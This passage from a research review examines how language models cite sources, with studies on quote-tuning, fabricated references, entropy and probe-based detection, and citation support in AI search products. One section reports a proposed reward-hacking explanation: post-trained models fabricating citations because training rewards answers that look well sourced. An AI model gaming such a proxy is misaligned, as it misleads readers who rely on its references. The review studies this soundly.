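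Overlap and accuracy also describe different parts of the response. ChatGPT gave a short answer and then an explanation, and the researchers measured overlap only in the explanation. When asked what "only you can" do according to Smokey Bear, GPT-J, an older open model, answered "Only you can remember" (the slogan is about preventing forest fires). Its explanation overlapped more with Wikipedia when the prompt included the Wikipedia instruction, but its answer was wrong with and without the instruction.

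Across the other models, the best instruction raised overlap by 5% to 105% of its original value. The largest gain was for FLAN-T5 XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model, on ELI5. For OpenAI's Text-Davinci-003, overlap rose by about 15% and accuracy on the three short-answer datasets rose by 5% to 21%, a much better result than ChatGPT's. Smaller models gained nothing or quoted less. A version of T5 that wasn't trained to follow instructions hardly responded, while the version that was trained to do so roughly doubled its overlap. A request for sources can therefore work only if the model has learned both the source's text and how to follow such a request.

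The method also worked with two other collections. Telling ChatGPT to use the US tax code when answering tax questions raised overlap with the code from 4.4% to 13.3% and accuracy from 52% to 55%. With PubMed, a database of medical research, overlap on one set of questions rose from 54.1% to 59.6% and accuracy from 48.2% to 49.6%. On medical licensing questions, both rose by less than one percentage point.

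A later test found a smaller effect. Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable by Design*, gave the best of these instructions to Llama-2-7B-Chat. Overlap rose only from 34.9% to 36.2% on Natural Questions and from 26.8% to 28.0% on ELI5. Answers became 12% longer on Natural Questions and 26% longer on ELI5. Three of the paper's five authors had worked on the original study, so this isn't an independent replication, and a search of preprints found no other replication.

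### Training a model to quote

Zhang and colleagues used the instruction as a baseline for Quote-Tuning, which trains a model to quote without being told to. It works as follows:

1. Sample several answers to each question from the model.
2. Compute each answer's QUIP-Score against Wikipedia.
3. Choose two answers of similar length, one of which quotes clearly more than the other.
4. Use direct preference optimisation to make the model favour the answer that quotes more.

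The pairs have similar lengths so that the model doesn't learn to write longer or shorter answers. Nobody marks the answers as true or false. Unlike an instruction, the training changes the model's weights, so it changes p(answer | question) itself.

On Natural Questions, the training raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's overlap with Wikipedia from 34.9% to 54.5%, while average answer length rose only from 116 to 118 tokens. Overlap on ELI5, which was not in the training data, rose from 26.8% to 41.4%. Three newer models of 7 to 9 billion parameters also quoted more after the same training.

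Zhang and colleagues then tested the model on TruthfulQA. The score for answers that were both truthful and informative rose from 46.6% to 51.5%, although the share of informative answers fell from 92.0% to 89.5%, partly because the model declined to answer more often. Declining can't explain the whole gain, because the model also did better on the multiple-choice version, where it has to rank the given answers. It ranked the best answer first on 32.8% of the 817 questions, up from 30.2%, a gain of about 21 questions.

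The TruthfulQA result is modest evidence that learning to quote a reliable source makes a model more truthful. An encyclopedia is especially likely to correct common misconceptions, so the gain may not carry over to obscure facts. On MMLU, accuracy fell slightly, from 46.4% to 45.7%. Only the trained model was tested on TruthfulQA, so the result doesn't show that the "according to" instruction would have the same effect.

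### When citing costs accuracy

The costs of a request for sources can be large when a model has to cite particular parts of what it has been given. In *OmniTrace*, Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied models that take text, images, audio and video as input. They asked multiple-choice questions about short clips, then repeated them with an instruction to cite a time span after each sentence that used the clip. These are the accuracies:

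| Model | Input | Without citations | With citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Video | 72.3% | 55.3% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | Video | 77.0% | 75.7% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | Audio | 76.3% | 70.7% |

The Qwen model answered about 51 fewer of the 300 video questions correctly, while MiniCPM answered about four fewer, a difference that could be chance. The prompt also asked for the chosen option on a final line, so some of these drops may come from answers that broke the format.

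Qwen lost this much accuracy while giving a valid time span in only 31% of its video responses. Of its 120 audio responses that contained a time span, 32 repeated the example from the instructions instead of basing the span on the clip.

Yan and colleagues also tested whether the cited parts had influenced the answer. They replaced those parts with silence or blank content and measured how much less probable the model's response became. For Qwen's audio citations, hiding the cited seconds lowered the probability about a third as much as hiding the same number of seconds chosen using the model's attention weights, which control how much it draws on each part of the input. For MiniCPM's video and document citations, hiding the cited parts had a larger effect. Whether a citation points to what the model used therefore depends on the model and the type of input.

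Training on citations can also make answers less accurate. In *C2-Cite*, Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer from supplied documents, using the same data with and without citation markers. The models trained with markers answered correctly less often. The proposed explanation is that the markers disrupt patterns the model learned from ordinary text and draw attention away from the content, but the comparison doesn't test this directly.

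The loss can sometimes be avoided. C2-Cite gives each citation marker a representation computed from the document it refers to, instead of treating it as an arbitrary symbol. Compared with ordinary training on the same citation data, this raised the correctness of Llama-3-8B's answers from 41.2% to 48.8% on one dataset and from 9.0% to 10.7% on another. On a third, where each question has many right answers, correctness fell from 16.0% to 13.8% even though the citations improved.

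Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, mostly found gains. They gave models documents and asked for a document number and an exact quotation after each claim. In one version the prompt only asked for this format, and in another the software blocked any token that would break it. For yes-or-no questions, the scores below average the F1 for "yes" and the F1 for "no". For lists, they measure word overlap with a reference answer:

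| Questions | No citations | Citations requested | Format enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical, yes or no | 38.6 | 81.8 | 63.9 |
| Biomedical, lists | 30.7 | 41.8 | 46.2 |
| Expert, yes or no | 49.0 | 60.7 | 38.5 |
| Expert, lists | 17.3 | 17.7 | 19.7 |

The jump from 38.6 to 81.8 is suspiciously large. Random guessing would score close to 50, so something may have gone wrong in the condition without citations, such as a model giving nearly everyone the same answer. The difference between requesting and enforcing citations is more informative. When the prompt only requested them, the models often answered yes-or-no questions without citing anything. Enforcing the format lowered both yes-or-no scores, and the score on the expert questions fell below the score without citations.

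Enforcing a citation format can lower a model's accuracy score without making the model assert anything false. If the model failed to produce the format after several attempts, the system replied that it couldn't answer from the documents, which doesn't match the reference answer. When the prompt asks for sources but nothing enforces the format, part of an apparent gain in accuracy may come from responses that didn't follow the request.

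A correct citation doesn't guarantee a correct answer. *Cite Pretrain* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to name documents from memory, and in 6.2% of examples the model named the right document but gave the wrong answer.

### Asking a search product to list its sources

Commercial search products already look up documents and cite them, so asking for sources may add little. Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Truth*, put 20 English questions about mental health to the free versions of ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overview. They asked each question five times as it stood and five times with "List your Sources." at the end, which gave 600 responses. These are the average numbers of citations:

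| Product | Question only | With the request |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 27.3 | 37.2 |
| Perplexity | 9.2 | 10.3 |
| Google AI Overview | 13.4 | 12.3 |
| All three | 16.6 | 19.9 |

Even ChatGPT's increase may be due to chance. A few of its responses had very large numbers of citations, and the standard deviation was 60.5. The increase was 9.9, with a standard error of about 8.6 if the 100 responses in each condition are treated as independent.

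The kinds of sources hardly changed. The largest shift was a rise of 2.1 percentage points in the share from government and public health sites. Nguyen and colleagues did not check whether the answers were accurate or whether the cited pages supported them, so the claims could have changed without affecting these figures. The results also provide little evidence about closed-book models, which have no search results to cite and may invent references instead.

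### Whether entropy falls

A search of preprints posted since June 2025 found no study that measured a model's entropy on the same questions with and without a request for sources. The closest figures come from Zhang and colleagues' test of the "according to" instruction. Perplexity fell from 4.96 to 4.55 on Natural Questions and from 3.93 to 3.56 on ELI5, so the average token became slightly more predictable. Average negative log-probability fell by about 0.09 nats per token on Natural Questions and 0.10 on ELI5.

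These drops in perplexity don't show that the model's confidence in its claims rose. Zhang and colleagues computed perplexity with the base model, Llama-2-7B, but the answers came from the chat version. Perplexity also leaves out the probabilities of alternative tokens, which entropy includes. The answers were also longer, which by itself tends to lower perplexity.

Other changes to the prompt can raise or lower entropy. *How Chain-of-Thought Works?* (2025) found much lower token entropy when the prompt called for step-by-step reasoning than with a standard prompt. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found that an assistant's entropy rose when it was given the beginning of a reply on a different topic from the one it would have chosen, while the same change lowered entropy in the base model. A request for sources might lower entropy when the named source fits what the model would otherwise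 have written, and raise it when the two conflict.

To test whether a request for sources changes the claims in an answer, researchers could sample several answers under each of the two prompts, remove the citations, and compute semantic entropy over the remaining claims. Comparing token entropy wouldn't be enough, because token scores also change with a prompt's wording, as Kim and Kang found. Researchers would also have to check the claims for accuracy, since entropy could fall whether the answers got better or worse. They would need to score the citations separately, because *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) reports lower entropy for fabricated citations than for real ones.

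## When models are asked for references: fabrication and whether confidence reveals it

Author names, journal titles and years follow familiar patterns, so a closed-book model can put together a convincing reference to a work that doesn't exist. A fabricated reference is easier to detect than most errors, because anyone can look for the work in a database.

### Separating the request for citations from the length of the answer

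Naboulsi tested whether asking models for citations makes them fabricate them. The predictions and planned analysis were registered in May 2026, before any answers were collected. The 900 questions cover US federal case law, scientific literature and medicine. A third of them concern well-known works and a third concern obscure ones. No real work answers the rest, so any reference a model gives for those is fabricated.

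The main experiment used twelve open models: base versions of Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and OLMo 2 (13 billion), and three successive stages of post-training for each. Every model answered every question once under each of four prompts:

- **Neutral:** the question alone.
- **Citations expected:** the question, plus a request for at least two academic citations in a standard format.
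- **Abstention permitted:** the question, plus an instruction to admit uncertainty about whether a source exists instead of guessing.
- **Length matched:** the question, plus a request for a detailed answer of at least three paragraphs, with no mention of sources.

Naboulsi included the length-matched prompt because length alone could raise the fabrication rate. Naboulsi counted an answer as fabricated if it contained even one fabricated citation, and longer answers have room for more citations. If each citation independently had a 30% chance of being fabricated, an answer with three citations would have a 66% chance of containing at least one fabrication, compared with 30% for an answer with one.

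An estimated 34.3% of the post-trained models' answers contained a fabricated citation when the models were given only the question, compared with 45.5% when they were asked for a longer answer and 73.8% when they were asked for citations. Asking for citations therefore raised the share by about 28 percentage points more than asking for a longer answer did (95% confidence interval 26 to 31).

But the length-matched prompt doesn't control for the number of citations. Models averaged 1.48 citations per answer when asked for them and 0.97 when asked only for length. Naboulsi later added three models and measured how much more the request raised fabrication in post-trained models than in base models. The odds ratio was 6.75 (1 would mean no difference), but adjusting for the number of citations lowered it to 2.28. Much of the effect therefore comes from post-trained models citing more.

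When the three original base models were asked for citations, their estimated fabrication rate fell from 9.0% to 0.8%, mostly because they stopped citing anything. The rate for a fourth base model, Qwen2.5-72B, rose from 48% to 72%, so the fall isn't a general property of base models.

The effect of each prompt also depended on the kind of question. These are the shares of answers with a fabricated citation, for the original twelve models together:

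| Question about | Neutral | Citations expected | Length matched | Abstention permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A well-known work | 16.2% | 44.9% | 13.8% | 11.4% |
| An obscure work | 29.4% | 50.9% | 30.3% | 8.2% |
| No real work | 55.0% | 60.8% | 68.1% | 13.9% |

Asking for citations worsened answers most on well-known works, where the models had the best chance of being right. This may be because the prompt asked for at least two citations, so a model that could name the right work still had to produce another. When there was no real work to cite, asking for a longer answer led to more fabrication than asking for citations.

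Allowing the models to abstain reduced the share of answers with any citation from 68% to 32%. Dividing the fabrication rates by these shares shows that about half of the answers with citations contained a fabrication under the neutral prompt, compared with about a third when the models could abstain. The models therefore dropped fabricated references more readily than real ones, so they must have had some information about which references were doubtful.

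The direction of these effects is more reliable than their size. A language model with web search judged most of the citations, and one person checked 150 by hand. That check suggested that about a fifth of the citations the model labeled fabricated were real, and that the model missed about a fifth of the fabrications. Naboulsi also found that the database search, run before the model's check, had accepted many fabricated citations as real. Without a correction for this, the advantage of the citation request over the length request was 12.6 points instead of 28.

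### Post-training makes models cite more

Post-trained models fabricated citations far more often than base models, but they also cited far more often. The table gives rates over all four prompts, with the last column calculated from the two before it:

| Model | Answers with a citation | Answers with a fabricated citation | Fabrication among answers with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 21% | 9% | 44% |
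| Same model, fully post-trained | 80% | 53% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 19% | 9% | 48% |
| Same model, fully post-trained | 84% | 41% | 48% |
| OLMo 2 13B, base | 5% | 3% | 62% |
| Same model, fully post-trained | 76% | 49% | 64% |

In two of the three families, answers with citations were about as likely to contain a fabrication after post-training as before it. Most of the increase in citing came during the first stage, when the models were trained on example answers.

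Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) make a more direct comparison in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, because they had every model fill in the same fields for a fixed number of references. They collected 108,000 references on computer science topics from nine open models. When asked for five references at a time, the base version of Qwen3-30B gave a correct title for 57% of them and the post-trained version for 55%. When asked for 15, the two versions gave correct titles for 33% and 34%. Post-training seems to have barely changed this model's knowledge of the literature.

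Naboulsi proposes that the increase comes from reward hacking, in which a model does better on a proxy for a goal but worse on the goal itself. If training rewards answers that look well sourced and nobody checks the sources, fabricated references receive as much reward as real ones. A simple scoring model that used only surface features of the citations scored the post-trained OLMo model's answer above the base model's 86% of the time. This fell to 52% when both answers had the same number of citations, so the scores depended mostly on how many citations an answer had.

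But the experiment can't show that rewards caused the fabrication, because it didn't vary them. A model that has only learned to follow instructions would also supply references on request, even if it hadn't learned any real ones. Naboulsi had predicted that fabrication would rise most steeply for obscure works, where the incentive to fabricate is strongest, but it didn't.

### How often models fabricate references

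*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) audited 69,557 citations that ten commercial models produced on 101 topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and language technology. Software searched three databases for each citation and scored the best match from 0 to 100, with 60% of the weight on the title and 20% each on the authors and year. A score of 80 or more counted as a match to a real work. The share of citations without a match ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

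Many of the unmatched citations were probably real works with mistakes in the details. About 58% of them scored between 65 and 79, and when a model with web search checked 75 citations in this range, it found 71 to be real. Lowering the threshold to 65 reduces the overall share without a match from 41.7% to 17.4%, with individual models ranging from 9.3% to 23.8%. It also changes the order of the models, so their ranking depends partly on how strict the matching is.

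Naser also compared two prompts. When the prompt asked for the most significant recent advances, 74.1% of citations had no match, compared with 55.0% when it asked for the most important and influential papers, and every model did worse on recent work.

Both of these rates are higher than the overall 41.7%, which is impossible if the two prompts account for all the citations. The likely reason is that some prompts supplied a list of papers and asked the model to pick five. Each model gave 1,515 responses. Asking about each topic in two framings, three times each, accounts for 606 of these, and a control without citations accounts for 303, leaving 606 for the prompts with lists. If each request from memory produced eight papers, the minimum it asked for, about 62% of the citations came from memory. With an average failure rate of about 65% on those and almost none on the listed papers, the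 overall rate would be about 40%, close to the reported 41.7%.

If this explanation is right, the rates for individual models understate how often those models fail when recalling papers from memory. The two framing rates are comparable with each other, but not with the rates for individual models.

Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, also found that restricting publication dates made references much less reliable. They gave four models 144 questions and asked for a paragraph with references in five ways, collecting 17,443 citations in all. These are the percentages that software matched to a real work:

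| Request | Claude Sonnet | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five references | 38.1 | 23.5 | 9.0 | 6.8 |
| Five, published within certain years | 11.9 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Eight, for a survey of several approaches | 47.5 | 20.3 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| Five, without claiming access to training documents | 34.9 | 17.5 | 7.8 | 4.5 |
| Eight, with all three constraints | 10.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

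When the only restriction was a date range, the models almost always gave years within it, but most of the references couldn't be found. The ranges all ended in 2025 and typically covered about five years, so they excluded many older works that the models were more likely to have learned.

The table somewhat understates the number of real references, because the software left 36% to 61% of citations unresolved. Of 35 unresolved citations checked by hand, 16 were fabricated, four were real and 15 remained uncertain. All five prompts asked for references, so the experiment compares kinds of request and can't show what happens when a prompt doesn't ask for them.

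Asking for more references at once can also lower their accuracy. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the share of correct titles from Mistral-Small-24B fell from 53% with five references per prompt to 34% with 15. Models were most accurate on the first two references they listed, so they may run out of works they can cite correctly, as GPT-4o seemed to run out of facts in long biographies. Citation style made no measurable difference.

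Other audits found an even wider range of failure rates. *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) checked 375,440 citations from 13 models across 40 areas of computer science and found that 14% to 95% were invalid, depending on the model. It also checked 56,381 published papers and confirmed invalid citations in 604. Sixteen people took about a month to review the 2,530 citations that the software had flagged.

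The newest models still fabricate references when they can't search. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models released up to May 2026 to supply it. The five models from 2026 fabricated references in 35% of their responses. GPT-5.5 named a real paper with a working identifier 76% of the time, but the journal, year and authors were also right in only 48% of its responses. Across all the models, author lists were the main problem, and models often gave the correct first author but invented the co-authors.

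Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10%, but it declined to answer 52% of the time. When it did answer, it fabricated 21% of its references, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rarely declined, fabricated 13% across all responses. The two models' tests weren't identical, but the comparison doesn't suggest that Opus 4.8 declined mainly when it would have been wrong.

### Whether fabrication needs a request

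In a control condition, Naser told the models not to cite specific papers, and none of the 3,030 responses contained a citation. Naser concluded from this that prompts induce fabrication. The result shows that the models followed the instruction, but not what they would have done without any instruction about citations.

Naboulsi's neutral prompt is a better test of unprompted citing because it contains only the question. Models cited at least one work in 68% of these answers, and many of the citations were fabricated. The wording of some questions may have called for a citation, so this isn't a pure measure of unprompted citing either. Still, it shows that models can fabricate references without a separate instruction to cite.

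Not asking for references may also replace one kind of error with another. In *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) generated 36 academic-style documents with Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot. Stricter citation requirements were associated with more invalid or inconsistent references, while unconstrained prompts more often produced unsupported claims about concepts.

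This result is tentative because it comes from only 36 documents, but it shows a problem with counting fabricated references alone. Suppose a model falsely writes that a drug halves the risk of stroke whether or not it is asked for sources, but cites an invented trial only when asked. An audit of references would record a fabrication only when the model was asked for sources, even though the model made the same false claim in both cases.

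### Entropy on questions with no answer

If a model's confidence were lower for fabricated references than for real ones, readers could check the least confident ones first. Mason and Anand tested several signs of fabrication in four open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters: OLMo-3, Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral. Their 200 questions fall into these groups:

| Kind of question | Number | Has an answer |
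|---|---|---|
| Common facts | 80 | yes |
| True but surprising facts | 20 | yes |
| Invented people or papers | 25 | no |
| Invented historical events | 25 | no |
| Future, private or impossible matters | 25 | no |
| Invented citations | 25 | no |

Across the 800 responses, token entropy had an AUROC of 0.757 for separating questions with an answer from questions without one. In a further test on five open models with up to 671 billion parameters, the AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.88, although the providers supplied probabilities for only the top five tokens. Stated confidence did worse than chance in the four small models, with AUROCs of 0.28 to 0.36, because the models expressed more confidence in plausible inventions than in facts they got right.

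An AUROC for separating answerable from unanswerable questions doesn't measure how well the entropy score separates right responses from wrong ones. If a model confidently gives the wrong capital of a country, its low entropy raises the AUROC because the question is answerable. Low entropy lowers the AUROC when a model correctly says that an invented treaty never existed, since that question is unanswerable. Mason and Anand note that refusals tend to have low entropy, so the score may become less useful as models get better at refusing.

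In a second test, which measured accuracy directly, the unchecked responses were 75.8% accurate, counting an appropriate refusal as correct. Checking the 30% of responses ranked as most suspect by entropy, and replacing any fabrications with a refusal, raised accuracy to 90.2%. Choosing which responses to check by length instead raised it to 87.6%. Entropy is therefore useful for deciding what to check, but length gave most of the same improvement.

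Mason and Anand also offer a proof that a model given only the question can't avoid some errors. Suppose someone asks what Dr Yamamoto's 2021 study of mitochondrial decay concluded. An honest model should answer if the study exists and abstain if it doesn't. If the model's probabilities depend only on the question, they are the same in both cases, so it can't give more than half the probability to answering when the study exists and more than half to abstaining when it doesn't.

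The proof is valid, but it doesn't explain why entropy should work where text fails, because the same model would have the same entropy whether or not the study existed. The proof also assumes the same model in both cases. If the study existed, the training text might mention it, and training would then produce a model with different probabilities.

### The reported reversal on citations

Mason and Anand report that fabricated citations have lower entropy than real ones, the reverse of the expected pattern. Their explanation is that a model can fluently write "Smith et al., 2024" without recalling any details, while recalling a real reference involves uncertainty about exact names and dates.

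This explanation is plausible, but the paper's evidence is limited. The paper reports no AUROC, average entropy or significance test for the reversal. The 25 questions about invented citations produced 100 responses across the four models, with no matching set of questions about real references. The paper also doesn't report how many real citations the comparison included. Its figure captions are inconsistent about fabrications in general, with one describing them as having high entropy and another as having lower entropy than answers to questions with a real answer.

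The only related numbers come from a combined method that looked up references in a database and used entropy for everything else. If the relationship between entropy and accuracy is reversed for citations, the combined method should do better than entropy alone. With 10% of responses checked, it was slightly less accurate (81.1%, compared with 81.7% for entropy alone). With 30% checked, it was slightly more accurate (91.8% compared with 90.2%), a difference of about 13 responses out of 800. Looking up references could help this much even if entropy were merely uninformative about them, so the reversal is still only a hypothesis, though one worth testing.

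### Low entropy with different references each time

An invented reference can have low average entropy and still change from one sample to the next. Suppose it has 40 tokens. At five of them, such as the start of a surname or a key word in the title, there are eight equally likely options, and at the other 35 there is only one. The average entropy is 5 × ln 8 / 40, or about 0.26 nats per token. Two samples will match at all five uncertain tokens only once in 8⁵, or 32,768, attempts on average.

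Now suppose the model cites a real paper, and only the format of the reference varies between samples. At ten of the 40 tokens, three forms are equally likely, such as a full first name, an initial or no first name. The average entropy is 10 × 1.10 / 40, or 0.27 nats, slightly higher than for the invented reference, even though every sample names the same paper.

Average token entropy would rank the real reference as less certain than the invented one. Agreement between samples would rank them correctly if it compared which works were cited rather than the exact wording. Maximum token entropy would also rank them correctly in this example, with 2.08 nats for the invented reference and 1.10 for the real one.

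Repeated sampling can expose an invented reference only if the reference varies between samples, though, and that requires the model to be uncertain at some point while writing it. If a model gives every token of a 40-token invented reference a probability of 0.99, the whole reference has a probability of 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%. Most samples will then contain the same invented reference, as happens with other self-consistent errors.

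### Checking which references recur

Naser's repeated runs give the best evidence here that recurrence identifies real references. The audit ran each prompt three times on each model and also compared titles across the ten models:

| Where the title appeared | Matched to a real work |
|---|---|
| One of three runs | 28.6% |
| At least two of three runs | 88.9% |
| One model only | 16.5% |
| Two models | 87.4% |
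| Three or more models | 95.6% |

An invented title that depends on several arbitrary choices is unlikely to appear twice, while a title that a model has learned can recur. Topaz and colleagues found another sign that inventions vary. For 50 of their passages, the missing reference had been fabricated in a published paper. The models' answers hardly resembled those earlier fabrications, with an average title similarity of 0.34 out of 1 and almost no shared identifiers.

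The filters may not work this well on references that a model produces from memory. Naser doesn't say whether the figures include the prompts that supplied lists of papers. If they do, many real titles recurred because they were in the prompts. Small mistakes in titles could also exaggerate the difference. If a model gets a real paper's title slightly wrong in a different way each time, the titles may match neither the database nor each other.

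Keeping only titles that recur across runs would also discard real references, since more than a quarter of the titles that appeared in only one run matched a real work. The discarded works would probably be mostly less famous papers. The real works in Naser's audit were already unusually prominent, with a median of about 360 to 1,130 citations depending on the model, compared with 50 to 100 for a typical paper in these fields.

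Agreement between closely related models deserves less weight. Of the titles listed by either GPT-5-mini or GPT-5-nano, 54% appeared in both lists, compared with 15% to 25% for most pairs of models. As with other errors, models with similar training may invent the same references, so it is better to compare models from different developers.

These results are consistent with Mason and Anand's claim about entropy, because the two measures can differ, as the 40-token example shows. But the studies used different models and questions, and neither measured both token entropy and recurrence on the same references. The 88.9% figure is the share of repeated references that were real, while the 0.757 for entropy is an AUROC, so the two can't be compared directly.

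### Other signs of a fabricated reference

The text of a reference gives some clues to whether it is fabricated, even without token probabilities or repeated sampling. Naser trained a classifier on features such as the number of authors, the year and the length of the title. Its AUROC was 0.876 on new citations from the same models and averaged 0.834 on models left out of its training. Unmatched references had fewer authors on average, and 5% of them included "et al.", compared with 22% of matched references. A developer could easily train a model to avoid these patterns. The audit also didn't reliably distinguish invented works from real works with mistakes, so the classifier doesn't either.

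Hidden states also contain information about fabrication, but a probe trained to detect truthfulness in general may miss it. Naboulsi trained a probe to separate true statements from false ones using the hidden states of a post-trained 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Its AUROC was 0.947 on ordinary statements but 0.434 on the model's own citations, which is no better than chance given the variation among probes trained on shuffled labels. A probe trained on citations had an AUROC of 0.886 on citations from new questions. Predicting question difficulty gave an AUROC of only 0.522, so the citation probe wasn't just detecting hard questions.

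Chen and colleagues found that probes can be even more specialised. In Qwen2.5-32B, separate probes for errors in authors, titles, years, journals and identifiers had AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.92 on the fields they were trained on, but only 0.46 to 0.59 on other fields. A probe that detects invented authors may therefore be almost useless for detecting an invented title in the same reference.

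## Experiments that separate verifiability from fluency

A citation can refer to a real work that doesn't support the claim beside it. Readers can easily miss this, because they judge a text partly by how well it reads and whether it has citations. Suppose a reader gives an answer up to five points for the writing, three for having citations, and two if the sources support the claims. A well-written answer whose citations support nothing would score 8 out of 10, while a clumsy answer whose citations support everything might score only 7, so we can't tell from the overall score whether the claims can be checked.

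An overall score can also hide an improvement. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) tested AI-Q, a system that writes research reports. After the researchers added guidance on citing, the share of properly supported statements rose from 64.5% to 69.6% (each figure has an uncertainty of three to four points), but the overall quality score stayed at 52.6.

### Rating each property separately

Liu and colleagues avoided this problem in 2023 by having people rate fluency, usefulness and citations separately. They measured verifiability in two ways. Citation recall is the share of statements about the outside world that their citations fully support, and citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they accompany.

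Suppose an answer makes three statements. The first has one citation, which fully supports it. The second has two citations that each support half of it. The third has one irrelevant citation. Recall is 2/3, because two of the three statements are fully supported. Precision is 3/4, because three of the four citations count. The two partial citations count because together they fully support the second statement and neither does so alone. An answer that cited every page on the web after each sentence would have high recall but very low precision.

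The researchers put 1,450 queries to each of four search products, and 34 annotators judged the responses. Fluency and usefulness are on a five-point scale:

| Product | Fluency | Usefulness | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.40 | 4.34 | 58.7% | 89.5% |
| NeevaAI | 4.43 | 4.48 | 67.6% | 72.0% |
| Perplexity | 4.51 | 4.56 | 68.7% | 72.7% |
| YouChat | 4.59 | 4.62 | 11.1% | 63.6% |
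| Average | 4.48 | 4.50 | 51.5% | 74.5% |

YouChat had the highest ratings for fluency and usefulness and the worst citations. Across the four products, usefulness and citation precision correlated at −0.96. With only four pairs of averages, this is weak evidence that useful answers have worse citations in general. Recall doesn't follow the same pattern, since Bing Chat had the lowest usefulness but only the third-highest recall.

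Liu and colleagues suggest that copying explains the correlation. Of the systems tested, Bing Chat stayed closest to the wording of the pages it cited. A copied sentence is almost certain to be supported by its source, but it may not be relevant to the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied sentences about biological evolution.

All four products received the same questions, but their answers differed in wording, length, content and sources. The study therefore shows that a fluent answer can have poor citations, but it does not show whether fluency itself affects how people judge those citations.

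### Newer audits

Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, collected about 3,500 of Google's AI Overviews on health questions. AI Overviews are the AI-written answers that appear above the search results. The researchers used a classifier called HallOumi to check whether the cited pages supported each statement. After correcting for the classifier's mistakes, they estimated that 56.7% of cited statements had support. One unsupported statement was advice to a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which none of the cited pages recommended.

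A further 20.8% of all statements were factual claims with no citation, which Liu and colleagues would count as failures of recall. Even if every other statement had a citation, recall would be at most about 45%. That is below the 2023 average, but the questions and graders differ too much for this to show a decline. Overviews lacked citations altogether more often on high-risk questions (17.6%) than on low-risk ones (6.4%).

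Agnoli and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 grade the overviews against criteria that physicians had written for each question. The accuracy scores were unrelated to the share of supported statements. This result doesn't rule out a modest relationship, because noise in either measure would hide one. The criteria cover only certain points in each answer, and the classifier disagreed with people on 19 of 100 statements.

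Answers can become more accurate while their sources support them less. The startup Oumi ran 4,326 searches for the New York Times in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had upgraded the model behind AI Overviews. According to the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, but the share of correct answers not fully supported by their linked pages also rose, from 37% to 56%. The share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported therefore fell from about 54% to 40%. Google objected that the test questions contain errors and don't resemble real searches. This objection casts more doubt on the percentages than on the change between rounds, since both rounds used the same test.

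*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) reports a much better result. Of 98,020 claims, 89% were consistent with the cited pages, 7% appeared in none of them, and 2.7% contradicted one. One reason for the difference is that this audit compared each claim with every page the overview cited, while Agnoli and colleagues used only the pages attached to each claim. The overviews in their study cited 8.5 pages on average, when they cited any, so a reader may have to search all of them to find the support for one claim.

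Definitions of precision also differ. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) accepts a citation if it supports some of a statement's key points, a looser rule than Liu and colleagues'. A newer system can therefore have higher precision only because the test is easier. Even so, *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Mao and colleagues, 2025) found citation accuracy of only 40% to 80% across search products and systems that write research reports.

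### Rewording the same sources

*The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* comes closer to isolating the effect of wording, because it starts from the same source passages and varies how far the answer departs from them. For each question, the researchers prepared five versions:

1. A list of extracts from the sources.
2. An answer built from exact quotations.
3. A paraphrase of those quotations.
4. A version that could condense and combine the quotations but not add to them.
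5. A version that could also add information without a source.

For 480 questions, 31 annotators rated fluency and usefulness, then judged whether the cited passages supported each sentence. The researchers also timed these judgements and divided each time by the same annotator's average for sentences from the quoted version. If an annotator averages 20 seconds per quoted sentence and takes 30 seconds to check a paraphrased one, the paraphrased sentence has a relative time of 1.5. No annotator checked the same question in two versions, so familiarity with the sources couldn't speed up the later check.

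As answers moved further from the sources, they became more fluent and useful, but they took longer to check and the share of fully supported sentences tended to fall. Paraphrasing alone raised the checking time by more than 40%. Sentences took longest to check, up to three times as long as quoted ones, when GPT-4 wrote the answers without sources and software added citations afterwards. Only 43.4% of those sentences had full support. Google's Gemini was about as fluent and useful as the condensed version, but only 15.0% of its sentences had full support.

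Time to verify measures how hard a sentence is to check, which recall does not capture. Two sentences can be fully supported, but one may take much longer to check because the reader has to work out how its wording corresponds to the source.

Comparing quotation with paraphrase is the best test of wording, because both should contain the same information, whereas the other versions also differ in content. For a question about how often to check blood sugar, the quoted version joined nine quotations, including one about recording the results for a doctor. The condensed version covered the same material in four sentences, so people may have found it more useful because it was shorter rather than because it was more fluent. Annotators didn't check whether any version was true.

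### Separating the effects with statistics

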